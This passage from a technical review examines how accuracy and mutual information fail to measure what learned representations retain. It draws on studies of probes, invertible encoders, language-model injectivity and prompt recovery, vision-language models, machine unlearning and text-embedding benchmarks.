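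Tonmoy then replaced the captions on the same clips with 16 standard ones that described only the tone of voice. Emotion accuracy rose from 22.1% with the original captions to 31.0%, while keyword accuracy fell by about 3 points. The gain appeared in all three repeats but was only about 2 points on a second emotion dataset, where the speech was improvised. Adding data about a feature may therefore do little unless the training task requires that feature.

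### Similar scores, different representations

Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, compared existing models instead of building special datasets. Their image models included ResNets and vision transformers trained with labels, SimCLR, several versions of DINO (which trains without labels), CLIP (which matches images to captions), and ViTMAE and I-JEPA (which predict hidden parts of an image). The speech models were Whisper, HuBERT, UniSpeech, Wav2Vec2, XVector, AudioMAE, MDuo and CLAP.

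They examined simple properties, which they call factors of variation. For images these were average hue, saturation and brightness, and for speech mainly the rate in words per second. They could also alter the inputs by shifting the colours, playing speech at between half and double speed, changing its pitch by up to an octave, or adding noise. They measured four things, using both linear probes and small neural networks.

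| Property | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | A probe's error in predicting the factor from the representation |
| Equivariance | A probe's error in working out how much the input changed, from the representations before and after; separately, how well a probe predicts the new representation from the old one and the size of the change |
| Invariance | Cosine similarity between the representations before and after JPEG compression (images) or added reverberation (speech) |
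| Disentanglement | The change in a probe's error on one factor when another factor changes |

The models differed on every measure, and their rankings changed from measure to measure. SimCLR represented brightness well but hue and saturation poorly. Plachouras and colleagues attribute this to its training, which varies hue and saturation at random, but that can't be the whole explanation, because brightness shifts are a common contrastive augmentation too. DINO did well on informativeness and disentanglement but represented the size of hue shifts notably poorly. The supervised vision transformer and I-JEPA did badly on disentanglement, so changing one colour property interfered with how they represented another.

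Among the speech models, Whisper gave the best estimates of speech rate. MDuo, which does well on general audio tasks, was among the worst when the probe was a small network. Wav2Vec2 registered changes in speed and noise but not in pitch. Reverberation barely changed the representations of AudioMAE, XVector, Wav2Vec2 and Whisper, but it did change those of HuBERT, MDuo and CLAP. Models that were better at estimating speech rate tended to be worse at predicting how altering the input would change the representation.

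The results also depended on the probe. For the supervised vision transformer, replacing the linear probe with a small network cut the error by 13 points for hue, 20 for saturation and 36 for brightness. The representation therefore contained much of the colour information that the linear probe missed.

Plachouras and colleagues conclude that models with similar downstream performance can differ substantially in these properties. The differences are convincing, but the paper has no table of downstream scores for the same models, so readers have to rely on other benchmarks for evidence that their performance is similar. The four measures also do not quantify how much information a representation retains. Even when the cosine similarity is 0.99, the representation may still carry information about a change in the input, since the remaining difference may be small but perfectly regular.

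### The cost of specialising an encoder

Khairi Atani, Harell and colleagues (2025) made a more direct before-and-after comparison in *How Universal Are SAM2 Features?*. They compared Hiera, a general-purpose image encoder, with SAM2's encoder, which started as Hiera and was trained further for segmentation (outlining objects in images and video). They froze both encoders and tested them on estimating depth, locating people's joints (pose) and writing captions. For each task, they trained a small network, called the neck, to convert the encoder's features into input for an existing task-specific decoder, which they also froze.

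They also passed the same image through a specialist model for the task and estimated the mutual information between the neck's output and the specialist's features, rather than between the image and its representation. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Task | Hiera score | SAM2 score | Hiera information estimate | SAM2 information estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (error, lower is better) | 3.21 | 3.07 | 10.35 | 10.33 |
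| Pose (average precision) | 73.3 | 69.8 | 8.03 | 7.95 |
| Captioning (CIDEr, a caption-quality score) | 116.8 | 114.2 | 6.37 | 6.35 |

Specialising in segmentation helped with depth, a closely related task, but hurt pose and captioning. A larger neck improved SAM2's pose score but did not close the gap. Khairi Atani and colleagues infer that specialisation discarded information. This is plausible, but tests with a neck of limited size cannot rule out that the information was still present in a form too difficult for the neck to extract.

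The information estimates add little to the comparison. For depth and captioning, the differences between encoders are no larger than the variation between runs. The estimates also describe the encoder and neck together, and they depend heavily on how the neck was trained. Training Hiera's neck both to do the task and to imitate the specialist raised the pose estimate from 6.7 to 8.1, although the encoder was frozen.

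In a further experiment, the researchers trained a neck for one task, froze it, and trained a second neck for another task on its output. Pose precision fell from 66.9 to 58.1 when the first neck had been trained for depth, and to 60.3 when it had been trained for captioning. Depth and captioning results also got worse when those tasks came second. By the data processing inequality, the first neck could not have added information about the image, and the second could not recover what the first had dropped. The first neck's score on its own task did not show this loss.

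### When the loss is harmless and when it matters

For one fixed, known task, there may be nothing wrong with discarding the rest. It may even help. Fountas and colleagues use a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the gap is at most

√((I(X;Z|Y) + C)/n),

where n is the number of training examples and C measures how much the encoder's own parameters depend on the training data. Information about the input beyond the label, I(X;Z|Y), loosens the bound because a classifier can memorise incidental details, such as the background behind each cat. Removing it tightens the bound, though a tighter upper limit does not guarantee a smaller gap.

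Discarding information can also protect privacy and improve robustness. If a hospital shares only the label-only code, no processing can recover B, C or D from it. An encoder that ignores watermarks gives the same output when a watermark changes. But accuracy on A cannot confirm either benefit, since the full copy scores just as well.

Discarding information can also save storage. In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) trained an image compressor to keep the information needed for all tasks whose answers stay the same under chosen transformations. On ImageNet, its files were over 1,000 times smaller than JPEGs, with no loss of classification accuracy. The compressor may not retain what other tasks need, such as tasks that depend on colour when the transformations include colour changes.

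Information loss that accuracy doesn't detect matters most when the task may change, as the pose results for SAM2 show. It also matters for rare cases. Suppose one patient in 200 has a rare leukaemia, and the encoder gives it the same representation as a common one. Missing all of these patients could be fatal to them, but it would lower the classifier's accuracy by only half a percentage point, which is well within the sampling error of a 1,000-image test.

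Audits of what information a model uses face a related problem. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model detects a patient's sex from a scan, and probes only its last layer. That layer may have dropped the information after earlier layers used it to reach the diagnosis. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that the patient's sex had not affected the diagnosis.

Lost information is hardest to recover when the representation replaces the original data, as in an archive that keeps only compressed codes. While the originals exist, a researcher who needs a missing feature can train another encoder on them. Memory may have a similar safeguard. Fountas and colleagues propose that the brain records experiences in detail first and compresses them later, because it often cannot tell at the time which details will matter. They suggest that even after compression, the hippocampus may keep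 details that the compressed memory in the neocortex has lost.

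## Can accuracy fall while the information is still there?

A probe's accuracy can fall, even to the level of guessing, while the representation keeps all the information about the label. For example, the mixed copy of the eight-bit record stores A XOR B, B, C and D, so A equals 1 exactly when the first two stored bits differ. If we plot those two bits as the corners of a square, the two corners where A is 1 are diagonally opposite. No straight line separates them from the other two, so the best linear probe gets three of the four corners right, an accuracy of 75%.

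Standard training does not find even that line. Logistic regression, a common linear probe, minimises log loss. Because A is independent of each stored feature taken singly, the loss is lowest when the probe gives every feature zero weight and each value of A a probability of 50%. Its accuracy is then no better than chance, although the representation retains all 8 bits of the record. A network with one small hidden layer could reach 100%.

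### Invertible encoders with good and bad scores

In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) showed the same effect in neural encoders. They were testing the InfoMax principle, a popular explanation for why label-free training works. According to this principle, a good encoder maximises the mutual information between the input and its representation.

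They cut images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection into top and bottom halves of 392 pixels each. One encoder processed each half, and training maximised an estimate of the mutual information between the two outputs. They then trained a linear probe to recognise the digit from the representation of the top half. A linear classifier on the raw pixels scored about 85%. Small networks trained with labels reached about 94%, which shows that better processing could help.

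The encoders in the main experiment were RealNVP networks with 30 coupling layers, an architecture that is invertible whatever its weights. A coupling layer splits its input into two parts, leaves one unchanged, and adds to the other an amount that a small network computes from the unchanged part, so anyone with the weights can compute the same amount again and subtract it. The true mutual information between the two representations therefore always equals that between the two half-images, and training on the exact value would have had nothing to improve.

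The estimate still rose during training, and the linear classifier's accuracy rose with it, above the pixel baseline. The estimators are lower bounds that rely on a critic, a function that scores how well a top half and a bottom half match. Training therefore favoured encoders whose outputs were easy for the critic to compare and also suited a linear classifier.

Tschannen and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to recognise digits from the representation, while training an encoder with the same architecture to make this as hard as possible. At first, the encoder's output was nearly a copy of the pixels and gave the baseline accuracy. As training went on, new linear classifiers fitted to the output became less accurate than classifiers fitted to raw pixels, although the encoder was still invertible. Similarly, a PNG file preserves every pixel of an image, but a linear classifier would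 probably do badly on its compressed bits.

A flexible enough probe could in principle undo the coupling layers and recover the accuracy lost with a linear probe. However, Tschannen and colleagues object that a highly nonlinear evaluation defeats the purpose of learning features that transfer efficiently. The probe's score also becomes a weaker measure of the encoder as the probe does more of the processing.

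Further experiments showed that good features and high information estimates do not always go together. In one, the encoder could discard information but started as a near copy of its input. The researchers added identical random noise to both halves, so the noise became shared information and discarding it would lower the true mutual information. An encoder that maximised mutual information should have stayed as it was. Instead, accuracy rose while the encoder became steadily harder to invert numerically, because it shrank some directions in its input much more than others.

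Another experiment compared critics. A more flexible critic can give an estimate closer to the true mutual information (a tighter bound). With one of the two estimators, a neural-network critic gave the highest estimate, but the representation learned with it gave barely better accuracy than raw pixels. The simplest critic, which combines the two representations through a single matrix, gave a lower estimate but clearly better accuracy. This is probably because a flexible critic can untangle the representations itself, so training puts less pressure on the encoder to do so.

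Finally, they trained convolutional and fully connected encoders to reach the same estimate, either 2 or 4 nats. The convolutional encoders were clearly more accurate, although the two types did equally well when trained with labels. The comparisons of critics and architectures showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. These datasets are small, and the effects may differ in size for large encoders. But one invertible encoder with poor accuracy is enough to show that low accuracy does not imply lost information.

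### Language models that keep prompts apart

Tschannen and colleagues designed their encoders to be invertible. Ordinary language models have a similar property without being designed for it. Most are decoder-only transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector, the hidden state, for each token at each layer. A hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt. The model uses that state to predict the next token.

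*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a model is almost surely injective, which means that different prompts produce different last-token states. This holds even though some of the network's components give the same output for many different inputs, and a single fixed-length vector has to represent prompts that may be thousands of tokens long. It is possible because a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has only finitely many prompts, while the vectors come from a continuous space.

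The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′, and looks at the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's parameters θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. The model combines smooth operations such as polynomials, exponentials and division by quantities that are never zero, so h is real-analytic. This means that h equals a convergent power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area.

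One setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, the network can pass on the last token's embedding and position. If they differ only in earlier tokens, one attention head can copy the first differing token into the last state. The parameters that cause a collision therefore have measure zero for each pair, and for all pairs together, because there are finitely many pairs.

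Random initialisation then avoids collisions with probability one if it draws the parameters from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. No such step can squash a region of parameter space with positive volume into a set with zero volume, so training almost never moves the parameters into the set that causes collisions.

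The theorem has exceptions. If two tokens have the same embedding, swapping one for the other does not change the hidden state. Rounding and non-smooth activation functions can also give different inputs the same hidden state. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer but notes that the guarantee about training does not cover common practices such as gradient clipping and low-precision updates.

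Nikolaou and colleagues tested six trained language models for collisions, counting two prompts as a collision if their last-token states were less than one millionth apart. They collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, compared all 5 billion or so pairs in each model, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest final-layer states were 0.62 apart. The researchers then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. This produced over 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, again without a collision. These searches still cover a tiny fraction of all possible prompts.

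### When different states are too close to tell apart

Injectivity guarantees that two states differ, but not by how much. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) had already studied pairs of prompts that are identical except that one repeats the final token. It showed that, under certain conditions, their last-token states get closer as the prompts get longer, until the difference is too small for a computer's number format to represent. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this result covers only that special case.

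Rounding hidden states can merge two that were distinct. Von Strauss rounded the hidden states of Llama 3 and Qwen models and found no collisions at 8 bits per number but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they stored the models' weights at 4 bits, but that changes the function that computes the states without rounding the states themselves.

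### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also provide an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one produces a matching state. With the first token known, it finds the second in the same way, and so on. Recovering a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V takes at most T × V trials. It usually takes far fewer because the algorithm uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

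SIPIT recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts tested on GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. SIPIT tolerates errors in the states as long as they are smaller than half the distance between the states of the two closest candidate tokens.

But SIPIT finds the prompt one token at a time, which requires the states at every position. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but finding the prompt from it is much harder. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so SIPIT needs at most about a million trials for a 20-token prompt. Checking every possible 20-token prompt against the last state would take about 10⁹⁴ trials. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method that uses only the last state to future work.

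Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also used the states at every position. For each token, their method adjusts a continuous vector until it reproduces the observed state, and only then looks for the nearest real tokens. On GPT-2, it recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly in its most thorough setting and 66.9% of 450 prompts in its standard one. Common function words caused most of the errors. SIPIT recovered every prompt in their comparison and was at least 27 times faster. The states contained the same information in every case, so the differences in success came from the search. (What recovery can reveal about representations that do lose information is a separate matter.)

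### Why the information retained cannot rank these encoders

For an injective encoder with discrete inputs, such as prompts, the representation fixes the input. No uncertainty about the input remains, so H(X|Z) = 0 and

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = H(X).

For an injective encoder, the information retained, I(X;Z), depends only on the distribution of inputs, so the full copy and the mixed copy both retain 8 bits. The theorem about language models also holds at initialisation, so a model with random weights retains exactly as much information about its prompts as a fully trained one. I(X;Z) therefore cannot measure anything the training achieved.

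Continuous inputs cause a different problem. Suppose X is a random number between 0 and 1 and the encoder copies it exactly to Z. Each binary digit of Z gives one more bit about X, and the digits never end, so the mutual information is infinite. It stays infinite if the encoder halves or squares the number.

I(X;Z) can be infinite even when the encoder discards part of the input. For example, it is infinite if the input is a pair of independent continuous random variables and the encoder copies the first and drops the second. It is also typically infinite for deterministic networks with continuous inputs and outputs, though it is always finite for an encoder with finitely many possible outputs, such as class labels. Tschannen and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the information between the two halves of an image, which is finite because neither half determines the other.

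Adding noise to the representation makes the information retained finite too. If a Gaussian signal has variance S and independent Gaussian noise has variance N, their sum carries

½ · log₂(1 + S/N)

bits about the signal. The answer now depends on the noise. Let the input be two independent Gaussian numbers, u and v, each with variance 1. One encoder stores only 10u and the other stores both u and v. The table gives the information each retains when every stored number receives noise of the same standard deviation.

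| Standard deviation of noise | Stores 10u (bits) | Stores u and v (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 6.64 | 6.66 |
| 0.01 | 9.97 | 13.29 |

The first encoder retains over three times as much information as the second when the noise is strong, but less when it is weak. Much of its advantage under strong noise comes from multiplying u by 10 before the noise is added, a reversible step that adds no information itself.

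Rounding creates the same dependence. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 carries log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits when sorted into 30 bins and 8.2 bits when sorted into 300. In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiment, any layer that gave all 4,096 input patterns different outputs retained exactly 12 bits. A lower estimate for such a layer could come only from the binning, and would show that training had moved some outputs close together relative to the width of a bin. That may be useful to know, but it doesn't measure how much information the network lost.

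If a device sends the representation over an unreliable link, or a database stores it at 4 bits per number, that noise or rounding is the right one to use when measuring information, and the result describes what will survive. For a network running in ordinary software, there is usually no such reason to prefer one noise level, so two researchers could choose different levels and rank the same encoders differently without either making a mistake.

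### Vision-language models that overlook what they encode

Practical systems also sometimes retain information that they fail to use. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, typically consists of an image encoder, a language model, and a small network called the projector that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. Someone who tests only the answers may blame the encoder for mistakes that arise in the projector or the language model.

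Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, separated these stages. They studied four image encoders, each connected to the same type of language model by training that left the encoder unchanged. On six visual tasks, they compared the full model's multiple-choice answers with a direct readout of the encoder. In the matching tasks, one image has a marked point and a second has four candidates. The direct readout picks the candidate whose features are most similar to those of the marked point, which requires no training. Only the depth task needed a trained readout. They also tested the full model with a blank image to see how well it could guess from the question alone.

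These are the results, as percentages correct, for DINOv2, the encoder with the best direct readout on five of the six tasks.

| Task | Direct readout | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part on two objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match a point after a change of light or viewpoint | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Say which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
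| Match artistic styles | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Find the different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

On four of the tasks, the full model did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. The other encoders showed similar gaps. Averaged over all four encoders, accuracy fell by 15 to 45 points, depending on the task.

The encoders also ranked differently by the full models' accuracy. The model built on DINOv2 was not the best on any task, so someone choosing an encoder by this measure would have rejected DINOv2, even though its features were the most useful for five of the tasks.

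Fu and colleagues then found that similar readouts still worked on the image features after the projector and through most of the language model's layers. On some tasks, performance dropped sharply, but only in the final layer. Adjusting the prompt helped little. When they fine-tuned one component at a time, changing the same number of parameters in each, fine-tuning the language model usually gave the largest improvement. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) likewise finds that image representations inside the language model compare well with those of strong image encoders.

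The comparison somewhat favors the encoder. The direct readout is given the locations of the marked points and set up to compare them, while the full model has to infer both the locations and the task from the question and the image. This helps explain the gap, but the readout's success still shows that the features contain the information it used.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested small open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families, and found that the gap depends on whether the thing shown has a name. In one task, the model had to find a given shape among four candidates. Some were familiar shapes, such as stars and circles, and others were random squiggles. The probe compared the model's internal representations of the shapes, using whichever layer worked best.

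| Model and shapes | Direct answer (%) | Answer after written reasoning (%) | Probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B, familiar | 54.1 | 97.3 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, squiggles | 29.0 | 27.3 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, familiar | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |

With familiar shapes, written reasoning brought the smaller model almost to the probe's accuracy. With squiggles, it did not help, and it made the larger model considerably worse. Shahgir and colleagues propose that the models turn shapes into words and compare the words, which fails when no word fits. Teaching a model arbitrary names for unfamiliar shapes improved its answers, which supports this explanation. Training it directly on the matching task improved them more, and the model then seemed to rely less on names. The larger Qwen3-VL models also had smaller gaps on squiggles, although the probe's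 accuracy did not rise steadily with size. Much of the improvement in their answers therefore came from better use of information that the smaller model already had.

### Unlearning that changes only the output

In machine unlearning, a developer tries to remove the influence of certain training data from a model, for instance because someone has asked for their data to be deleted. The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without that data, but this takes a lot of computation. Faster methods modify the existing model, and researchers often judge them by whether the modified model's outputs resemble those of a retrained one. If the goal was to forget a whole class of images, accuracy on that class should fall to zero.

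Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, showed how little a fall in accuracy proves about whether a representation has lost information. They took a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and froze its encoder, so the representation of every image stayed exactly the same. They then retrained only the last layer to copy the original outputs while never choosing the class it was meant to forget. This took 6.2 seconds. Accuracy on that class fell to zero, and the model matched or beat most established unlearning methods on tests of its outputs, including a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether particular images were in the training data.

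Established unlearning methods can also leave information about the forgotten class in the encoder. Jeon and colleagues froze the encoders from several of these methods and trained new last layers on 2% of the original training data, including the forgotten class. Accuracy on that class rose to over 82% for three of the methods (Bad-T, SALUN and RL), compared with at most 41% for a model retrained from scratch.

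To measure this, they propose the Information Difference Index. At each layer, they estimate the mutual information between the features and a yes-or-no label for whether the image belongs to the data to forget. They subtract the estimate for a retrained model, add up the differences across layers, and divide by the same total for the original model. An index of 0 means that the total information matches the retrained model's, 1 means that it matches the original's, and a negative value means that the method removed more than retraining would have.

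The table shows results on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. COLA is the researchers' own method, which changes the features directly.

| Method | Accuracy on forgotten class (%) | Test accuracy on other classes (%) | Information Difference Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 0 | 95.6 | 0 |
| SALUN | 0.01 | 95.4 | 0.94 |
| RL | 0.07 | 95.7 | 0.83 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 95.4 | −0.06 |
| COLA | 0 | 95.4 | 0.01 |

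SALUN and SCRUB have almost identical accuracies, but by this index SALUN's encoder is close to the original and SCRUB's is close to a retrained one.

The true mutual information may differ much less than these figures suggest. Whether an image shows a ship depends only on the image, so an encoder that gives different images different representations retains all of this information, even if it has never trained on ships. Jeon and colleagues obtained their estimates by training networks to pick out the forgotten data, so the estimates reflect how easily such networks can do so. The 41% for the retrained model fits this reading, since features learned from the other nine classes already helped somewhat in recognising the tenth.

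For unlearning, ease of extraction is arguably the right thing to measure. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can replace its last layer, and the experiment with 2% of the data shows how easily that can bring a forgotten class back.

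## Would testing on many tasks solve the problem?

Most of the failures so far came from testing on a single task, so an obvious remedy is to test on many. A representation that has lost information will do badly on any task that needs it, and with enough varied tasks, few losses can go undetected. In the two-digit experiment, adding a test on the small digit was enough to reveal the collapse.

The remedy works well on the eight-bit record. The table gives the best accuracy that any probe could reach on each feature, in percent.

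| Encoder | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 100 | 50 | 25 | 6.25 | 45.3 |
| Full copy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mixed copy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Noisy copy | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Parity-only | 50 | 50 | 25 | 6.25 | 32.8 |

Accuracy on A alone ranked label-only above the noisy copy, but average accuracy ranks the noisy copy higher. An encoder with perfect scores on all four features must also retain all 8 bits, because the features together determine the record. But parity-only scores at chance on every feature, as an encoder that stores nothing would, although it retains 1 bit. Only a task that depends on both A and B would detect that bit.

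A representation that allows perfect scores on a set of tasks must retain at least as many bits as the joint entropy of the tasks' labels, which is at most the sum of their separate entropies. A yes-or-no label has at most one bit of entropy, so if a photograph contains many thousands of bits, it would take at least that many yes-or-no tasks to show that a representation retains them all.

### What a benchmark such as MTEB covers

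Researchers often compare text encoders, or embedders, on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). *When is an Embedder More Promising than Another?* (Darrin, Formont and colleagues, 2024) used a version with 56 datasets, including 15 for retrieval (finding passages relevant to a query), 12 for classification, 11 for clustering, 10 for rating how similar two sentences are in meaning, and 4 for reranking search results.

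A benchmark of 56 datasets is far broader than any single test, but the datasets overlap. IMDB and Amazon polarity, for example, both test whether an embedder's vectors can be used to tell positive reviews from negative ones. An embedder gets no credit on the similarity tasks for keeping a sentence's exact wording, since paraphrases should get similar vectors. The average can also hide a serious loss. If an embedder's score on one dataset fell from 100 to 0, its average over the 56 datasets would fall by less than 2 points.

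*FLARE* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems, both practical. Public test sets leak into training data, which inflates scores. Also, a company choosing an embedder for its contracts or medical records usually has no labelled examples of its own, so it can't check whether the public ranking holds for those documents.

### When one representation is better for every decision

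Suppose a battery could include every possible task, where a task is any set of actions with a payoff for each combination of action and target value. By a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell, one representation would do at least as well as another on every task exactly when the second can be produced from the first by adding noise (or by discarding or relabelling values), without using any further information about the target.

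If adding noise to one representation can produce another, the first is at least as good for every decision. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains that someone with the first can always add the noise and then follow whatever rule suited the second. The converse is harder to prove. It implies that if no such noise exists, the second representation is better for some decision. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) proved the converse for targets with two possible values. Other statisticians extended the result to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction.

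Among the encoders of the eight-bit record, the full copy and the mixed copy are each at least as good as all the others for every decision. The noisy copy and label-only are incomparable, because the noisy copy is better for decisions about B and label-only is better for decisions about A.

Representations P and Q, from the comparison of accuracy with bits, are incomparable even for a single label. P shows a fair binary label 70% of the time and is otherwise blank, while Q always shows a value, which is wrong 10% of the time. Adding noise to Q cannot produce P, because P sometimes reveals the label with certainty and Q never does. Adding noise to P cannot produce Q, because guesses based on P are right at most 85% of the time, while Q is right 90% of the time.

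Blackwell's theorem then implies that each is better for some decision. Q gives higher accuracy. But suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 10 and abstaining scores 0. Someone with P can answer when the label is visible and abstain otherwise, which scores 0.7 on average. Always answering from Q would average 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so someone with Q does best to abstain every time and score 0. If the other scores stay the same, P becomes better than Q once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 2 points.

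The same reversal can appear in plain accuracy on a different task. Suppose annotators replace the label with "unclear" at random in 10 of every 21 examples, and a classifier has to predict what they wrote. With P, the best classifier repeats the label when it is visible and answers "unclear" otherwise, and it is right 51.0% of the time. With Q, the best classifier always answers "unclear" and is right 47.6% of the time. The same method can turn any decision problem with finitely many actions into a classification task with random labels.

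Darrin and colleagues state a version of the theorem in terms of error rates alone. One embedder can simulate another exactly when it allows an error rate at least as low on every classification task. This is the strongest argument for testing on many tasks, because accuracy on all of them would show whether either embedder can simulate the other. Often, though, neither embedder would be better on every task, and Darrin and colleagues note that two embedders are generally not comparable.

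Counting bits does not resolve this. *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information for Linear Codes* (2024) defines three senses in which one channel can be better than another, and lists conditions under which a channel that sometimes erases a bit is better than one that sometimes flips a bit. The table applies these conditions to Q's error rate of 10%.

| How often P must show the label | What this ensures |
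|---|---|
| 53% | P has at least as much information as Q about the label, however common each value is |
| 64% | P also has at least as much information about any other target that the representations reflect only through the label |
| 80% | P is at least as good as Q for every decision |

At 70%, P meets the first two conditions but not the third. It has more information than Q about the label and about everything that depends on it, yet Q gives better accuracy.

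Rauh and colleagues give an example in which the difference in bits is larger. A target has three possible states, and an agent can consult only one of two signals. One action earns 1 in the second state, another earns 1 in the third, and no action earns anything in the first. The first signal carries 0.31 bits about the state and lets the agent earn 0.5 on average. The second carries 0.66 bits but lets the agent earn only 0.375, because it is most useful for identifying the first state, where the choice of action makes no difference. Rauh and colleagues also prove that the second signal carries at least as many bits as the first whatever the probability of each state.

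Measuring representations with a single number, whether accuracy or bits, always results in a ranking or a tie. When two representations are incomparable, meaning each is better than the other for some use, that result is wrong for at least one use.

### Measuring the shortfall

If one representation cannot simulate another exactly, it may still come close. The statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced deficiency to measure how far it falls short. To find the deficiency of U relative to V, take the best possible attempt to imitate V by adding noise to U, and measure how much the imitation differs from the real V:

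δ(U→V) = min over M of the average of ‖M(U) − V‖.

Here M is any deterministic or random way of processing U, and the average is over inputs. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. Deficiency ranges from 0, when U can simulate V perfectly, to 1. The deficiency of V relative to U may be quite different from that of U relative to V.

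We can calculate δ between P and Q for the binary label. The best imitation of Q from P repeats the label when P shows it and tosses a coin when P is blank. This imitation is right 85% of the time, while Q is right 90% of the time, so δ(P→Q) = 0.05. The best imitation of P from Q erases the shown value 30% of the time. It is blank as often as P, but it shows a wrong value 7% of the time, which P never does, so δ(Q→P) = 0.07.

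These numbers limit the loss from choosing the wrong representation. Darrin and colleagues show that the error rate with U can exceed the error rate with V by at most δ(U→V) on any classification task. P's error rate on the plain label is 5 percentage points higher than Q's, which is the maximum. For other decisions, the limit grows with the range of payoffs. When the payoff is 1 for a right answer and −10 for a mistake, the range is 11, so choosing Q over P can lose at most 11 × 0.07 = 0.77. The actual loss is 0.7.

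Deficiency therefore gives a guarantee about tasks that nobody has tried, which a finite battery cannot. But it compares two representations, so a small deficiency doesn't show that either retains much of the input. It is also very hard to estimate for real embedders, because it requires finding the best of all possible imitations.

### Predicting one embedding from another

Darrin and colleagues replace deficiency with a quantity they can estimate, information sufficiency. It measures how much knowing one embedder's vector for a text reduces uncertainty about another's:

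I_S(U→V) = uncertainty about V − uncertainty about V given U.

They estimate both terms by fitting mixtures of Gaussian distributions. An embedder's score is its median information sufficiency for the other embedders in the pool. A high score means its vectors predict most of the others' vectors well. The calculation needs a collection of texts but no labels.

They scored 34 text embedders and compared the ranking with MTEB's. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other, was 0.90 for the average over all 56 datasets. By type of task, it ranged from 0.78 for reranking to 0.89 for retrieval. They also ranked models that represent molecules and compared the ranking with results on 31 tasks, such as predicting toxicity. The correlation was 0.94. The molecular models included a network with random weights. Some trained models scored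 below it, and all of those also did worse than it on the tasks.

The agreement did not hold in a harder setting. Jiang and colleagues tested eight embedders, six of which produce vectors of more than 3,500 numbers, on 11 datasets released after the embedders were trained. The correlation averaged −0.12. They attribute this to the Gaussian mixtures, which fit poorly in so many dimensions (mutual information is hard to estimate reliably in general). When they estimated the same quantity with normalising flows, networks that learn a reversible map from the data to a simple distribution, the correlation rose to about 0.70. It was lowest for classification, at 0.56. On 10 of the 11 datasets, the three embedders they ranked highest included at least two of the true top three.

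Darrin and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect estimate would depend on which encoders are in the pool. Suppose the pool contains the full copy and three label-only encoders. Every pair shares exactly 1 bit, so all four get the same score, although the full copy retains eight times as much information. Its other 7 bits don't raise its score because no other encoder in the pool has them. Similarly, an embedder's score wouldn't rise for keeping an unusual property of a text that no other embedder in the pool keeps.

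Information sufficiency also lacks the directionality that makes deficiency useful. The full copy can simulate label-only perfectly but the reverse is impossible, yet their mutual information is 1 bit in either order. If computed exactly, I_S(U→V) and I_S(V→U) would always be equal, so any difference between them comes from the limits of the fitted models.

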